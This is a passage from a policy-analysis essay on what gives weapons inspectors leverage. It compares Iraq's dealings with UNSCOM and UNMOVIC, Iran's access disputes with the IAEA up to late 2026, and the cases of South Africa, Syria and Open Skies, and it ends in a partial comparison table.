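Iraq's late concessions could not have caused the split in the Security Council, because they came after it. Russia and China were already asking for more time for inspections on 27 January, according to RFE/RL, when Blix was at his most critical. Blix said that Iraqi initiatives accelerated from the end of that month. By 31 January Philip Gordon, who co-wrote *Iraq Crisis after the Blix Report*, thought France might veto a resolution for war. The destruction of the missiles gave opponents of war a better argument for a position they already held.

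Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors probably mattered more. Gordon writes that when the Council adopted Resolution 1441, many people expected Iraq either to reject inspections completely or to surrender everything. Iraq did neither, and each day without a discovery weakened the case for war. If Iraq had rejected inspections, according to Gordon, other governments would readily have backed force, and France had hinted that it would follow a determined United States. This forecast came from one analyst, and four years without inspections had not persuaded France, Russia or China to support an attack. But the Council had not given Iraq a final opportunity in those years. If Iraq had refused that opportunity in November 2002, France at least would probably have found a war harder to oppose.

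American plans also divided the Council, regardless of what Iraq did. The United States had openly sought a change of government in Iraq since the late 1990s. Eisenstadt wrote in January 2003 that American policy was to use inspections to create favourable political conditions for an invasion, because officials had already concluded that only a new government would disarm Iraq. Historians still disagree about the officials' motives. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, distinguishes a security school, which stresses fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, from a hegemony school, which stresses a wish to preserve and extend American dominance. Convincing proof of disarmament might have prevented the war if the security school is right, but probably would not have if the hegemony school is. Either way, Iraq had little reason to trust that compliance would prevent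 an invasion. *Sanctions with Inspectors* rates American threats in 2002 and 2003 as highly credible, but American assurances as much less so.

The evidence that Iraq tried to divide its opponents is stronger for the 1990s than for 2003. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how Saddam's government publicised Iraqi suffering to divide the United States from its partners. Braut-Hegghammer reports that in early 2003 Amir al-Saadi said war was coming and Iraq was not trying to escape it. He and his colleagues did not want to add to the case for it.

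Because of the split, the United States and Britain did not get the resolution they wanted, but they invaded anyway. The governments that Iraq's cooperation had impressed were willing to vote against a war but not to fight to prevent one. By then Iraq had destroyed at least 30 missiles it might have used against the invaders.

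## Iran and the IAEA, 2003–2026

Iran denies ever having sought nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had admitted making banned weapons and had to prove that they were gone. Iran may legally own nuclear material as long as the IAEA can account for it. Western officials suspect that Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003. They think the uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites could be evidence of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

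### Access that Iran could take back

In 2003 Iran reached a deal with Britain, France and Germany. That December it signed an additional protocol with the IAEA, which it began applying without ratifying. Inspectors gained the access the protocol provides for, but Iran had not bound itself to continue. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, the month the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council.

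The Council first told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency. When Iran did not, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, the last in 2010. Iran had to suspend uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. It also had to stop work on heavy water, which some reactors use.

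The 2015 nuclear agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, suspended the sanctions and limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor Iran's compliance for as long as its commitments lasted. The text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) also required Iran to "cooperate fully as the IAEA requests" so that the agency could resolve all outstanding issues.

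The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later withdrew much of the additional access it had given. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol for a second time and stopped letting inspectors into the workshops where it made and tested centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also stopped giving the agency early designs of new nuclear facilities. The IAEA says this last step broke a legal obligation, and that no other state with significant nuclear activities and a similar safeguards agreement refuses to follow the rule. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors.

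Iran still let inspectors visit its declared plants and measure its uranium. But inspectors could no longer count its centrifuges, so they could not rule out that Iran was equipping another plant. Before the June 2025 war, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency cancelled its first visit when the attacks began, and a year later it still did not know exactly where the plant was.

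Iran had a grievance in 2021 because the United States had abandoned the 2015 deal first. That could explain why Iran withdrew access it had offered under the deal, but not why it had failed since 2019 to give what AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026) quotes as "technically credible answers" about the uranium traces. Iran owed those answers under its safeguards agreement, which it signed decades before the deal.

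### The finding of June 2025 and the first attacks

On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes this as the first such declaration against Iran in nearly two decades. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. It put off reporting these findings to the Security Council to give Iran time to respond.

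Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA assessed that the attacks had affected seven plants that held nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor. Iran later said that the new Isfahan plant had also been attacked.

The last full estimate of Iran's uranium dates from 13 June 2025:

| Enrichment level | Uranium in gas form |
|---|---|
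| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency estimated the rest. The 60% material was about a twentieth of the uranium gas, but if Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by an IAEA yardstick. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site, according to The Straits Times, but has not been able to check. That amount would be enough for at least four weapons by the same yardstick.

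Iran's July 2025 law suspended cooperation with the IAEA, but inspectors were back at the Bushehr power plant on 27 and 28 August, according to the agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 9 September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities, including the bombed ones. By mid-November the agency had visited many of the undamaged sites, but Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association.

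### How snapback works

The Council could have lifted its sanctions in 2015 and relied on passing new ones if Iran broke the agreement. But Russia or China could then have protected Iran with a veto. The governments that negotiated the agreement avoided this problem with snapback, a procedure that restores sanctions unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. It reverses the usual effect of a veto:

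1. The Council suspends the old sanctions, but they remain available.
2. A party to the agreement complains that Iran has broken its commitments.
3. To keep the sanctions suspended, the Council has to pass a resolution saying so.
4. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, including one that made the complaint.
5. If no resolution passes in time, the old sanctions return without a further vote.

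Suppose Iran's cooperation satisfies Russia but not France. Under the Council's ordinary rules, Russia could veto new sanctions. Under snapback, France could veto the resolution needed to keep the old sanctions suspended, and Russia's veto would be useless because Russia would want that resolution to pass. Iran would therefore have to satisfy every permanent member to be safe from UN sanctions. Iraq was in a similar position in the 1990s, when a single permanent member could prevent the Council from lifting the embargo.

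Western governments triggered snapback in 2025. The Arms Control Association reports that the sanctions resolutions returned after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the 2015 deal. The resolutions applied again from 28 September 2025, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran's promise of access in the Cairo agreement, made less than three weeks earlier, did not prevent their return.

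Russia and China rejected the result of snapback. It had bypassed their vetoes, but it could not make them apply sanctions they considered invalid. Iran also calls snapback unlawful, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

The dispute also left governments divided over what Iran had to do. If the old resolutions apply, Iran must stop all enrichment, even to fuel a power station; otherwise it may enrich uranium as long as it meets its safeguards obligations. In November 2025 the Board sided with the Western governments and asked the IAEA to report on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions. The agency has since been unable to determine whether Iran is still enriching. If it found that Iran was, one permanent member could treat the enrichment as a violation and another as lawful.

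### From many sites to one, and then to none

The Board made its request in a resolution on 20 November 2025, in which it also demanded that Iran account for its uranium and give inspectors access. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. In early February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels and the new enrichment plant. Iran answered that both had come under illegal military attack.

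American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, advising on verification. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). The IAEA stopped its inspections. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

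Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June for what the agency called a regular quarterly visit. A week later, the United States bombed Iran early in the morning, and the Board repeated its demand for information and access later that day.

Later in June, Washington and Tehran reached an interim deal. Grossi said it required Iran to admit inspectors, but Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to do so. Tehran insisted on keeping important sites closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Iran was therefore withholding access it already owed the agency in order to bargain with the United States.

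No inspector entered any Iranian nuclear facility during the next reporting period, which ran through the summer. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors argued that the IAEA's Statute had required this report all along. They listed each time the Board had put it off and said that the Board's patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. Cooperation did get worse during those months, but the United States and Israel also started a second war, so the decline does not show that patience failed.

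The September visit to Bushehr came about three months after the previous one, as a quarterly inspection would. The fact that it began three days after the vote is therefore weak evidence that the referral produced any access.

### The autumn of 2026

In late September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, negotiated indirectly with the American envoy Steve Witkoff in New York and later said that Iran had presented a plan. A month later Grossi asked the Security Council for help getting immediate access, which he called "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He also told the Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, though this did not show where the uranium was.

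In its report of 13 November, the IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" and asked Iran to let inspectors return step by step. The agency was also increasingly worried about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it had never inspected, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. At the Board's meeting four days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes their complaint that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, meaning that inspectors no longer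 had an unbroken record of its location and quantity.

On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, demanded that the IAEA first condemn the strikes. Iranian state media added that access would have to be part of a final agreement and follow practical American steps to lift sanctions, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The IAEA could condemn the strikes itself, but lifting the sanctions was up to the United States.

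### Iran's case and the agency's

In its defence, Iran can cite the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all member states and has declared that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter and international law. Grossi reminded the Board of this on the day Israel first attacked. Iran lost plants to bombing even though it had admitted inspectors to them and the agency had been measuring the uranium there. Other states might reasonably ask what protection they gain by declaring their facilities.

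Iran also fears that the agency's work helps its enemies plan attacks. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, one day after the Board's finding, and the second war began one day after the IAEA reported activity near the bombed sites. In September 2026, Iran's envoy called the first attack "solid proofs of the sponsors' hidden agenda", according to Mint.

The timing is suggestive but does not show that the agency caused either attack. Governments are unlikely to plan campaigns of that size in a day. The IAEA had seen the vehicles at Isfahan in commercial satellite images, which others could buy. President Trump also claimed to have detailed surveillance of the mountain near Natanz, saying, "We know everybody that's moving at Pickaxe." At most, the agency's findings probably gave Israel and the United States a public justification for attacks they already had other reasons to make.

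Gharibabadi said that the IAEA probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. There is no public evidence that this was its purpose, but an honest report on the damage could still help the United States, a member of the agency's Board, make that assessment. Iraq had also suspected inspectors of gathering intelligence, but it had less reason to expect that their findings would guide bombing.

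This danger is a better reason to limit what inspectors publish than to keep them out of the undamaged sites. The agency already knew about most of those sites, and some are laboratories and small research reactors. Iran admitted inspectors to many of them in autumn 2025, after the first war, so it did not then regard every visit as an unacceptable risk. The second war may have changed its judgement, but Iran accepted two visits to Bushehr while that war continued, so safety alone does not explain why it refused visits everywhere else.

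The agency's position is also difficult. If it waits for peace, it may lose track for years of enough uranium for ten weapons. If it accepts Iran's conditions, other states may conclude that they can suspend inspections during a dispute. Its offer of gradual steps is reasonable, but it will learn nothing unless Iran accepts at least some of them.

### Whether access changed votes on the Board

The Board voted three times between November 2025 and September 2026, and Iran allowed less access before each vote than before the last.

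| Vote | What Iran had recently allowed | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Many undamaged sites | Demanded information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Bushehr only | Repeated the demand and threatened further action | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Nothing since early June | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

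Russia, China and Niger voted against the resolution each time. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* reports their opposition in November 2025, and other news reports do so for the later votes. One of the Board's 35 members did not vote in June or September 2026 because it owed the agency money.

The resolutions gained support as Iran closed more sites, even though the Board was moving from a demand for information to a referral, a more serious step that might have been expected to win fewer votes. This suggests that Iran's partial access in 2025 had kept a few governments from supporting a resolution, and that they went back to supporting enforcement once Iran withdrew that access. In the terms of the worked example, the access was a concession, and these governments had small margins.

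Other explanations are possible. Some members may have wanted to give Iran more time and decided after a year that they had given it enough. Western governments may have lobbied harder. The tallies alone do not show which countries changed their votes or why, and a net change of four votes is small.

Eight countries still abstained in September, including Brazil, South Africa, India, Egypt and Thailand, according to Xinhua's *伊朗批评国际原子能机构理事会通过的伊核决议* (2026). Iran had admitted no inspectors for three months by then, so partial access does not explain these abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, used them to argue that the resolution did not represent an international consensus, since about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support.

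### Russia and China

The evidence is clearer for Russia and China, whose vetoes matter most. They opposed the West when Iran was letting inspectors into many of its undamaged sites, when it let them into only Bushehr, and when it let them into none. This suggests that partial access was not their reason for protecting Iran, since their support should then have weakened as access disappeared.

The summer of 2026 comes closest to showing how Russia and China would respond if Iran gave inspectors no access. Iran allowed none anywhere that summer, and both countries still voted against reporting it to the Security Council. The Bushehr visit in September came after the vote, so it cannot have caused their opposition or their rejection of snapback a year earlier.

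The comparison with 2006 supports the same conclusion. Iran gave inspectors at least as much access in 2006 as it did in the summer of 2026. Yet Russia and China let the Security Council impose sanctions in the years after 2006 and opposed even a referral in 2026, so something other than the amount of access must have changed.

Wider rivalry with the United States is the most likely explanation, but the voting record alone is not enough to rule out other causes. Since 2006, the United States has made and left a nuclear agreement with Iran and bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards. Russia and China might have objected to those actions even if they had been on good terms with the United States. In their joint statement with Iran in September 2026, they objected that the referral risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter."

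Russia also has an interest in inspections at Bushehr, which give some assurance about the fuel it supplies, so Iran may have kept the plant open partly to satisfy Moscow. But no Iranian document comparable to the Iraqi oil records has emerged to show such a plan. Bushehr was also the easiest site to open, since it held none of the highly enriched uranium in dispute and had escaped the attacks of June 2025.

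Iran's larger offers of access seem aimed at Washington. It made inspections of the bombed sites conditional on an end to the war, sanctions relief and a final agreement, all of which depended mainly on the United States. Russia and China could block new penalties in the Council but not stop the bombing. Iraq had similarly made its largest concessions in 1998 to the two governments that were threatening to attack it.

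Partial access had not protected Iran from those attacks. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, when inspectors were still measuring Iran's uranium, and did so without the Council's approval. The attacks badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also ended the agency's ability to verify the stockpile. Inspectors had checked all but 8 kg of the estimated stock of 60% enriched uranium before the attacks, but by November 2026 they could not say where any of it was.

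## What gives inspectors leverage

Inspectors have leverage when they can obtain what the inspected party would rather withhold. Bombing does not seem to give them leverage, since the strikes of 2025 and 2026 left the IAEA knowing less about Iran's uranium than before. Former inspectors, diplomats and analysts have proposed several conditions that might. Most of these people drew on Iraq, and some were also defending their own records there.

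Smooth inspections are a poor sign of leverage, because inspectors can avoid trouble by asking for little. Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM until 1997, told Scoblic and Rice in *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that routine visits to factories UNSCOM already knew caused few disputes, and that the confrontations came when it searched places Iraq had not declared. An inspectorate that gave up such searches could report good cooperation while learning much less.

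### Agreement among the imposing parties

Ekéus thought agreement in the Security Council mattered most, and he called political problems the "single, dominant and only reason" for UNSCOM's failure. Inspectors who meet a locked door can only report it, and the inspected party has little to fear from the report unless it expects governments to act. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN at the time, writes in *Developments at the UN* that Saddam noted the Council's divisions before he shut UNSCOM out in August 1998. Greenstock adds that the abstentions on Resolution 1284 gave it "less political force".

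Ekéus had an interest in this explanation, since it places no blame on his own inspectors. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he also put part of the blame on the British government, which he said had forced UNSCOM's dissolution despite American doubts.

Governments that agree about a danger can still disagree about what to do. Ekéus was convinced that France, Russia and China all worried about Iraq's weapons but abstained on Resolution 1284 because they wanted a clearer promise to lift sanctions. Greenstock recalls that in June 2001 senior French officials told Britain they believed Saddam was still developing chemical and biological weapons. Yet France was among the governments that opposed keeping the sanctions without convincing evidence of a threat.

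The imposing parties can sometimes restore agreement by asking less of one another. In 2001 Russia blocked a British and American plan to let Iraq import everything except the goods on a list of items with possible military uses. After the attacks of 11 September, American and Russian negotiators each made concessions, and the Council unanimously adopted such a list in May 2002. In the worked example's terms, narrower sanctions reduced the burden of enforcement on governments troubled by the harm to Iraqi civilians. But the members had agreed only on the list and still disagreed about using force.

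### A penalty and a reward

Ekéus asked why Iraq should have cooperated "if there was no carrot and no stick". Sanctions were meant to provide both, because the Council could keep or lift them. In his thesis *Responding to Saddam* (2000), US Navy lieutenant Daniel Murphy examined military threats using four tests of a successful threat from the economist Thomas Schelling. The target must have more to gain by complying than by holding out. The demand must be definite, with a deadline. The target must have a last clear chance to avoid the harm, and the party making the threat must visibly accept some risk.

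Murphy applied Schelling's tests to three American attacks on Iraq. He found that the January 1993 attack was tied to a demand and won compliance, while the attacks of September 1996 and December 1998 were punishments and failed to win it. This evidence is thin. The 1996 attack answered an Iraqi move against the Kurds, so it had little to do with inspections. France joined the bombing in 1993 but not in 1998, so agreement among the imposing parties may explain the difference as well as the tests do. Murphy concedes that outsiders could not tell what had influenced Saddam.

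Threats also lose force with use. According to The Conversation, Ekéus was good at judging when he could present Iraq with a credible threat without exhausting the Council's patience, and Iraq often gave in before any attack. Robert Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that Libya gave up its secret nuclear programme after watching the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Kelley, who had inspected both countries for the IAEA, also describes Libya's programme as failing, so Libya may have needed little pressure to give it up.

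A reward works only if the inspected party believes it will arrive. According to a British government paper of March 2002, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq considered the lifting of sanctions under Resolution 687 "an unattainable goal". Iraq thought the terms were so ambiguous that the United States could always deny that Iraq had cooperated enough. Resolution 1284 offered to suspend sanctions earlier, but Ekéus thought this was in one way worse for Iraq, because its officials could not plan around relief that might end. He still expected Iraq to accept the resolution after some persuasion, but it held out for almost three years.

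The British paper admitted ambiguities and explained that the five permanent members had been unable to agree. Vague terms can help divided governments pass a resolution, but they give the inspected party less reason to trust what the resolution promises.

A threat can also make the reward less believable. According to Greenstock, Russian and French diplomats described a fatalistic mood in Baghdad in November 2001. The Iraqis expected the United States to attack them after Afghanistan, so they saw no point in responding to Resolution 1284. The fatalism cannot have been complete, because Iraq agreed ten months later to let inspectors return, when an attack looked even more likely. Still, a threat gives the inspected party a reason to comply only if it thinks compliance will prevent the attack.

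### Carnegie's plan for coercive inspections

In August 2002, as American officials talked openly of war, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published an alternative, *Iraq: A New Approach*. Carnegie's president, Jessica Mathews, proposed "comply or else" inspections, in which "or else" meant overthrowing Saddam Hussein's government. The United States would promise not to invade as long as inspections were working. In return, the Security Council would create a military force to get inspectors into any site at any time.

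Charles Boyd, a retired American air force general, worked out the details. Ground units would wait on the Jordanian border and in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. UNMOVIC's chairman would choose the sites without asking the Council and decide whether soldiers should accompany the inspectors. During an escorted inspection, Iraq would have to keep its aircraft on the ground and its troops in place throughout the surrounding region, and the force would attack any that moved. Boyd expected the disarmament phase to take less than two years but opposed setting a deadline, and Mathews argued that a deadline would encourage Iraq to stall. Major obstruction, or a pattern of it, would free the United States to invade.

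Threats of war had often divided the parties imposing inspections. Iraq backed down in November 1998 when British and American strikes were imminent, but when the two countries bombed it a month later, every other Council member criticised them, according to Greenstock. The Council then took a year to agree on a new inspectorate. Mathews thought that this time an American threat could unite the Council. France, Russia and China believed that only the Council could authorise force and did not want Washington to bypass it, so they had a reason to approve a limited use of force that the United States would accept.

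Later events only partly supported her argument. Three months later the Council voted unanimously to send inspectors back, but it created no force to accompany them, and it split when the United States wanted to invade.

Several objections to the plan come from its own contributors or from other people who had studied the inspections:

- Saddam might not believe the threat. Patrick Clawson, writing in the Carnegie collection, noted that three American presidents had used heated language about overthrowing him and achieved little. Saddam might also expect his neighbours to deny American troops the access they needed.
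- The threat would be hard to sustain. Duelfer did not discuss the plan itself, but he thought the cost of keeping such a threat in place would be "huge" and that Iraq would use the time to divide the Council again.
- The force had to look harmless and dangerous at once. Boyd wanted it small and international enough not to resemble an invasion force, but also able to become one quickly, with no critical task left to America's partners.

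The American promise was also weak. Mathews would have let Washington keep calling for Saddam's removal as long as it didn't act on this while Iraq complied. She compared this to American policy towards Cuba, but no American army was waiting on Cuba's border. The plan also left room for the United States to decide on its own that Iraq had obstructed the inspectors, which would have reopened the Council's argument about when force was justified.

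Even a perfectly credible military force could not have recovered records that a government had burned, though it could have gotten inspectors into sites. In early 2003, Iraq opened almost every site promptly without a UN army present, and the remaining disputes were mostly about missing evidence.

Those months are the closest test of Carnegie's idea. Iraq faced a credible threat but had no credible promise that it could avoid war by complying, so the episode shows that a threat can get inspectors into sites, but not whether combining the threat with such a promise would have worked.

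### Information and independence

Information from other sources makes it riskier for the inspected party to leave things out. UNSCOM added up the weapons and materials that Iraq had imported or produced and compared the total with what Iraq had used or destroyed. Inspectors used the difference to work out what they still had to find. Mathews writes that UNSCOM uncovered secret deals between Iraq and more than 500 companies in over 40 countries. According to Ekéus's chapter in the Carnegie collection, more than 30 governments gave UNSCOM intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly.

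Scientists and engineers were another possible source. Duelfer wanted inspectors to question them without Iraqi officials present and to offer sanctuary to those who needed it before they would talk. He used to tell officials in Washington that UNSCOM could have learned a great deal if it had 100 American residence permits to hand out. He also thought that perhaps a handful of UNSCOM's hundreds of "no notice" inspections had caught Iraq unprepared.

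Outside information can also be wrong. In February 1995 a defector gave UNSCOM a credible account of Iraq's banned materials, but Blix (2004) says in *The Importance of Inspections* that the leads defectors supplied before the 2003 invasion all proved misleading. Inspectors with access to sites can check such tips, which is one reason Blix thought they had avoided the intelligence agencies' mistakes.

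Inspectors need intelligence from governments, but this conflicts with their need for independence. Ekéus recommended that the inspectorate's head of information come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, because Washington trusted those countries' intelligence services. He also wanted an inspectorate to tell each government how useful its tips had been, and to keep that feedback secret from other governments. These arrangements would keep the intelligence coming, but they would make it harder for Russia or China to believe that the inspectors worked for everyone.

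UNSCOM's experience gave them grounds for doubt. From 1996, UNSCOM used listening devices inside Iraq to learn whether Iraqis were moving things out of the inspectors' way. Ekéus admits that there were "clumsy efforts" to exploit this system for other purposes, which harmed UNSCOM's credibility. Blix, who headed the IAEA in the 1990s, told Onderco in *Oral History Interview with Hans Blix* (2016) that UNSCOM once chose every member of an IAEA team except its leader. He was sure the CIA was behind the choice.

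Blix also suspected that UNSCOM's aggressive manner had provoked some of the Iraqi refusals that others later took as evidence of hidden weapons. His own inspectors at the IAEA treated the head of Iraq's nuclear programme courteously, as a fellow scientist, and Blix says UNSCOM later copied this approach with very good results. UNSCOM's staff called the IAEA's inspectors "bunny huggers" and were called "rambos" in return. Blix was a party to this rivalry, and the IAEA had to explain why it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991.

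If all the parties imposing inspections trust the inspectorate, it can give them a common set of facts, but it cannot make them agree on a response. The Security Council rejected Ekéus as head of UNMOVIC, despite strong US support for him, and accepted Blix. In March 2003 ministers on both sides of the argument about war quoted Blix's findings, but they were no closer to agreeing on what to do.

### The burden of proof

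If the inspected party bears the burden of proof, inspectors can report a failure when its account is incomplete, even if they haven't found a hidden weapon. Resolution 687 put this burden on Iraq, but Duelfer thinks it shifted to the inspectors once Security Council members began to ask whether UNSCOM's remaining questions justified the harm sanctions caused.

Iraq and some permanent members of the Security Council wanted UNSCOM to commit to a precise list of tasks. Ekéus refused because inspectors cannot know in advance where an investigation will lead. His reasoning was sound, but when an investigation has no fixed end, the inspected party finds it hard to believe that it will ever receive its reward for complying.

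Nobody can prove that a large country contains no hidden weapons, so governments have to decide when the evidence is good enough. Blix told Onderco that by 1997 and 1998 the IAEA could see nothing left of Iraq's nuclear programme. It did not say outright that nothing remained, because the United States "would have jumped at us". He said Washington wanted to keep the question open for Iraq but was willing to close it for South Africa. South Africa's record of cooperation was much better, which may justify the difference. But an inspected party may doubt that more evidence will help if it sees the same uncertainty treated differently in another case.

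### Automatic consequences

When a penalty takes effect automatically, the parties imposing it don't need a new vote, in which one of them could be bought off or change its mind. The embargo on Iraq stayed in force unless the Council lifted it, and snapback restored the sanctions on Iran without a vote in favour of restoring them. Under Boyd's plan, Iraqi obstruction would similarly have cancelled the American promise not to invade.

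An automatic penalty is only useful if it fits the offence. Invasion would be out of proportion to a lost key, so Iraq could obstruct inspectors in small ways at little risk. A lighter automatic penalty, such as another month of sanctions for each site closed to inspectors, might deal with minor obstruction better, though the parties imposing it would still have to agree on what counted as closing a site. Joseph Cirincione of Carnegie listed other measures, stronger than words but short of war, that the Council had not tried, including cuts to Iraq's transport and postal links.

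Automatic penalties can also lose their leverage once imposed. After snapback restored the UN sanctions in September 2025, the threat of it could no longer influence Iran. The procedure also could not make Russia and China apply the sanctions.

### South Africa: disclosure after disarmament

South Africa secretly built seven nuclear devices and had dismantled them by 1991, when it joined the NPT. In 1993 it disclosed the programme and invited the IAEA to visit any place connected with it. Kelley, the only nuclear weapons engineer on the agency's staff, checked South Africa's account of the weapons in about 30 working days, though colleagues needed hundreds more to reconcile the uranium figures. South Africa did not let inspectors investigate the foreign suppliers who had helped it evade sanctions, or the military systems that might have delivered the bombs. Kelley thinks these limits were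 reasonable and says they did not hinder the inspection.

South Africa had destroyed most of its weapons records, as Iraq had, and the agency did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or accounted for. Yet governments trusted South Africa enough to let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection. Candour was easier for South Africa partly because it had not belonged to the NPT while it built the bombs. Its admission exposed no breach of that treaty, whereas each Iraqi admission exposed another lie. The inspectors needed little leverage, because South Africa had already decided that openness served its interests. The case is therefore more useful for understanding when governments volunteer evidence than how inspectors can extract it.

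### Syria: one stockpile declared, another hidden

In August 2013 a chemical attack on Damascus suburbs killed more than 1,400 people, according to Anadolu Agency. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on 27 September the Security Council unanimously ordered it to give up its chemical weapons. AP (2026) attributes Syria's decision to Western pressure, while TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* credits Russian diplomacy. Both accounts are plausible, since Russia's proposal gave Syria a way to avoid an American attack. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, announced the destruction of the declared stockpile in August 2014.

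Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more. Chemical attacks continued. The Security Council's resolution had threatened penalties for non-compliance, but imposing them required another vote. In 2017 Russia vetoed a resolution on a sarin attack and then blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed the Syrian government. Russia could cite Syria's partial disclosure in its defense, but a likelier reason for the vetoes is that Russia had been fighting on the Syrian government's side since 2015. The OPCW, where no member has a veto, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls this penalty "largely symbolic".

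Syria's cooperation changed after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. OPCW inspectors began a series of visits in February 2025, and in May 2026 the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. That July its executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus, a day after the United States said it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The OPCW's head praised Syria's cooperation again in November, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The new government wants better relations with the West, and disclosing the hidden weapons may help it a lot while doing it little harm, because it can blame them on Assad.

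### Open Skies: when the stricter party leaves

The Open Skies Treaty took effect in 2002 and lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Russia allowed most flights but limited their length over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and kept them away from part of its border with Georgia. The United States cited Russian violations when it left the treaty in November 2020. Its European allies also objected to the limits, but they stayed because they valued the flights Russia still allowed, which the United States needed less because it had spy satellites.

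Russia's partial compliance was thus enough for the allies but not for Washington, though it is hard to say whether this caused the split. If Russia had allowed every flight, the American government would have lost its main stated reason for leaving, but it was sceptical of such agreements in general. Leaving was a poor penalty, because the United States gave up its own flights over Russia and left its allies to manage without it. Russia then demanded assurances that the remaining members would not share their photographs with Washington, did not get what it wanted, and left in 2021, which ended all flights over Russia under the treaty.

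### Comparing the cases

The table roughly rates each case on the conditions above. "Partly" in the column on automatic consequences means existing sanctions stayed in place unless the Council lifted them.

| Case | Imposing parties agreed | Credible penalty | Believable reward | Independent information | Burden on inspected party | Automatic consequences | Inspectors seen as neutral | What inspectors obtained |
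|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1920–27 | Partly | At times | Yes | Weak | Partly | No | No | Most weapons, little on secret work |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Less over time | At times | Doubtful | Strong | On paper | Partly | No | Most weapons, incomplete proof |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | On inspections, not force | Yes | Doubtful | Mixed | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Nearly all sites, late evidence |
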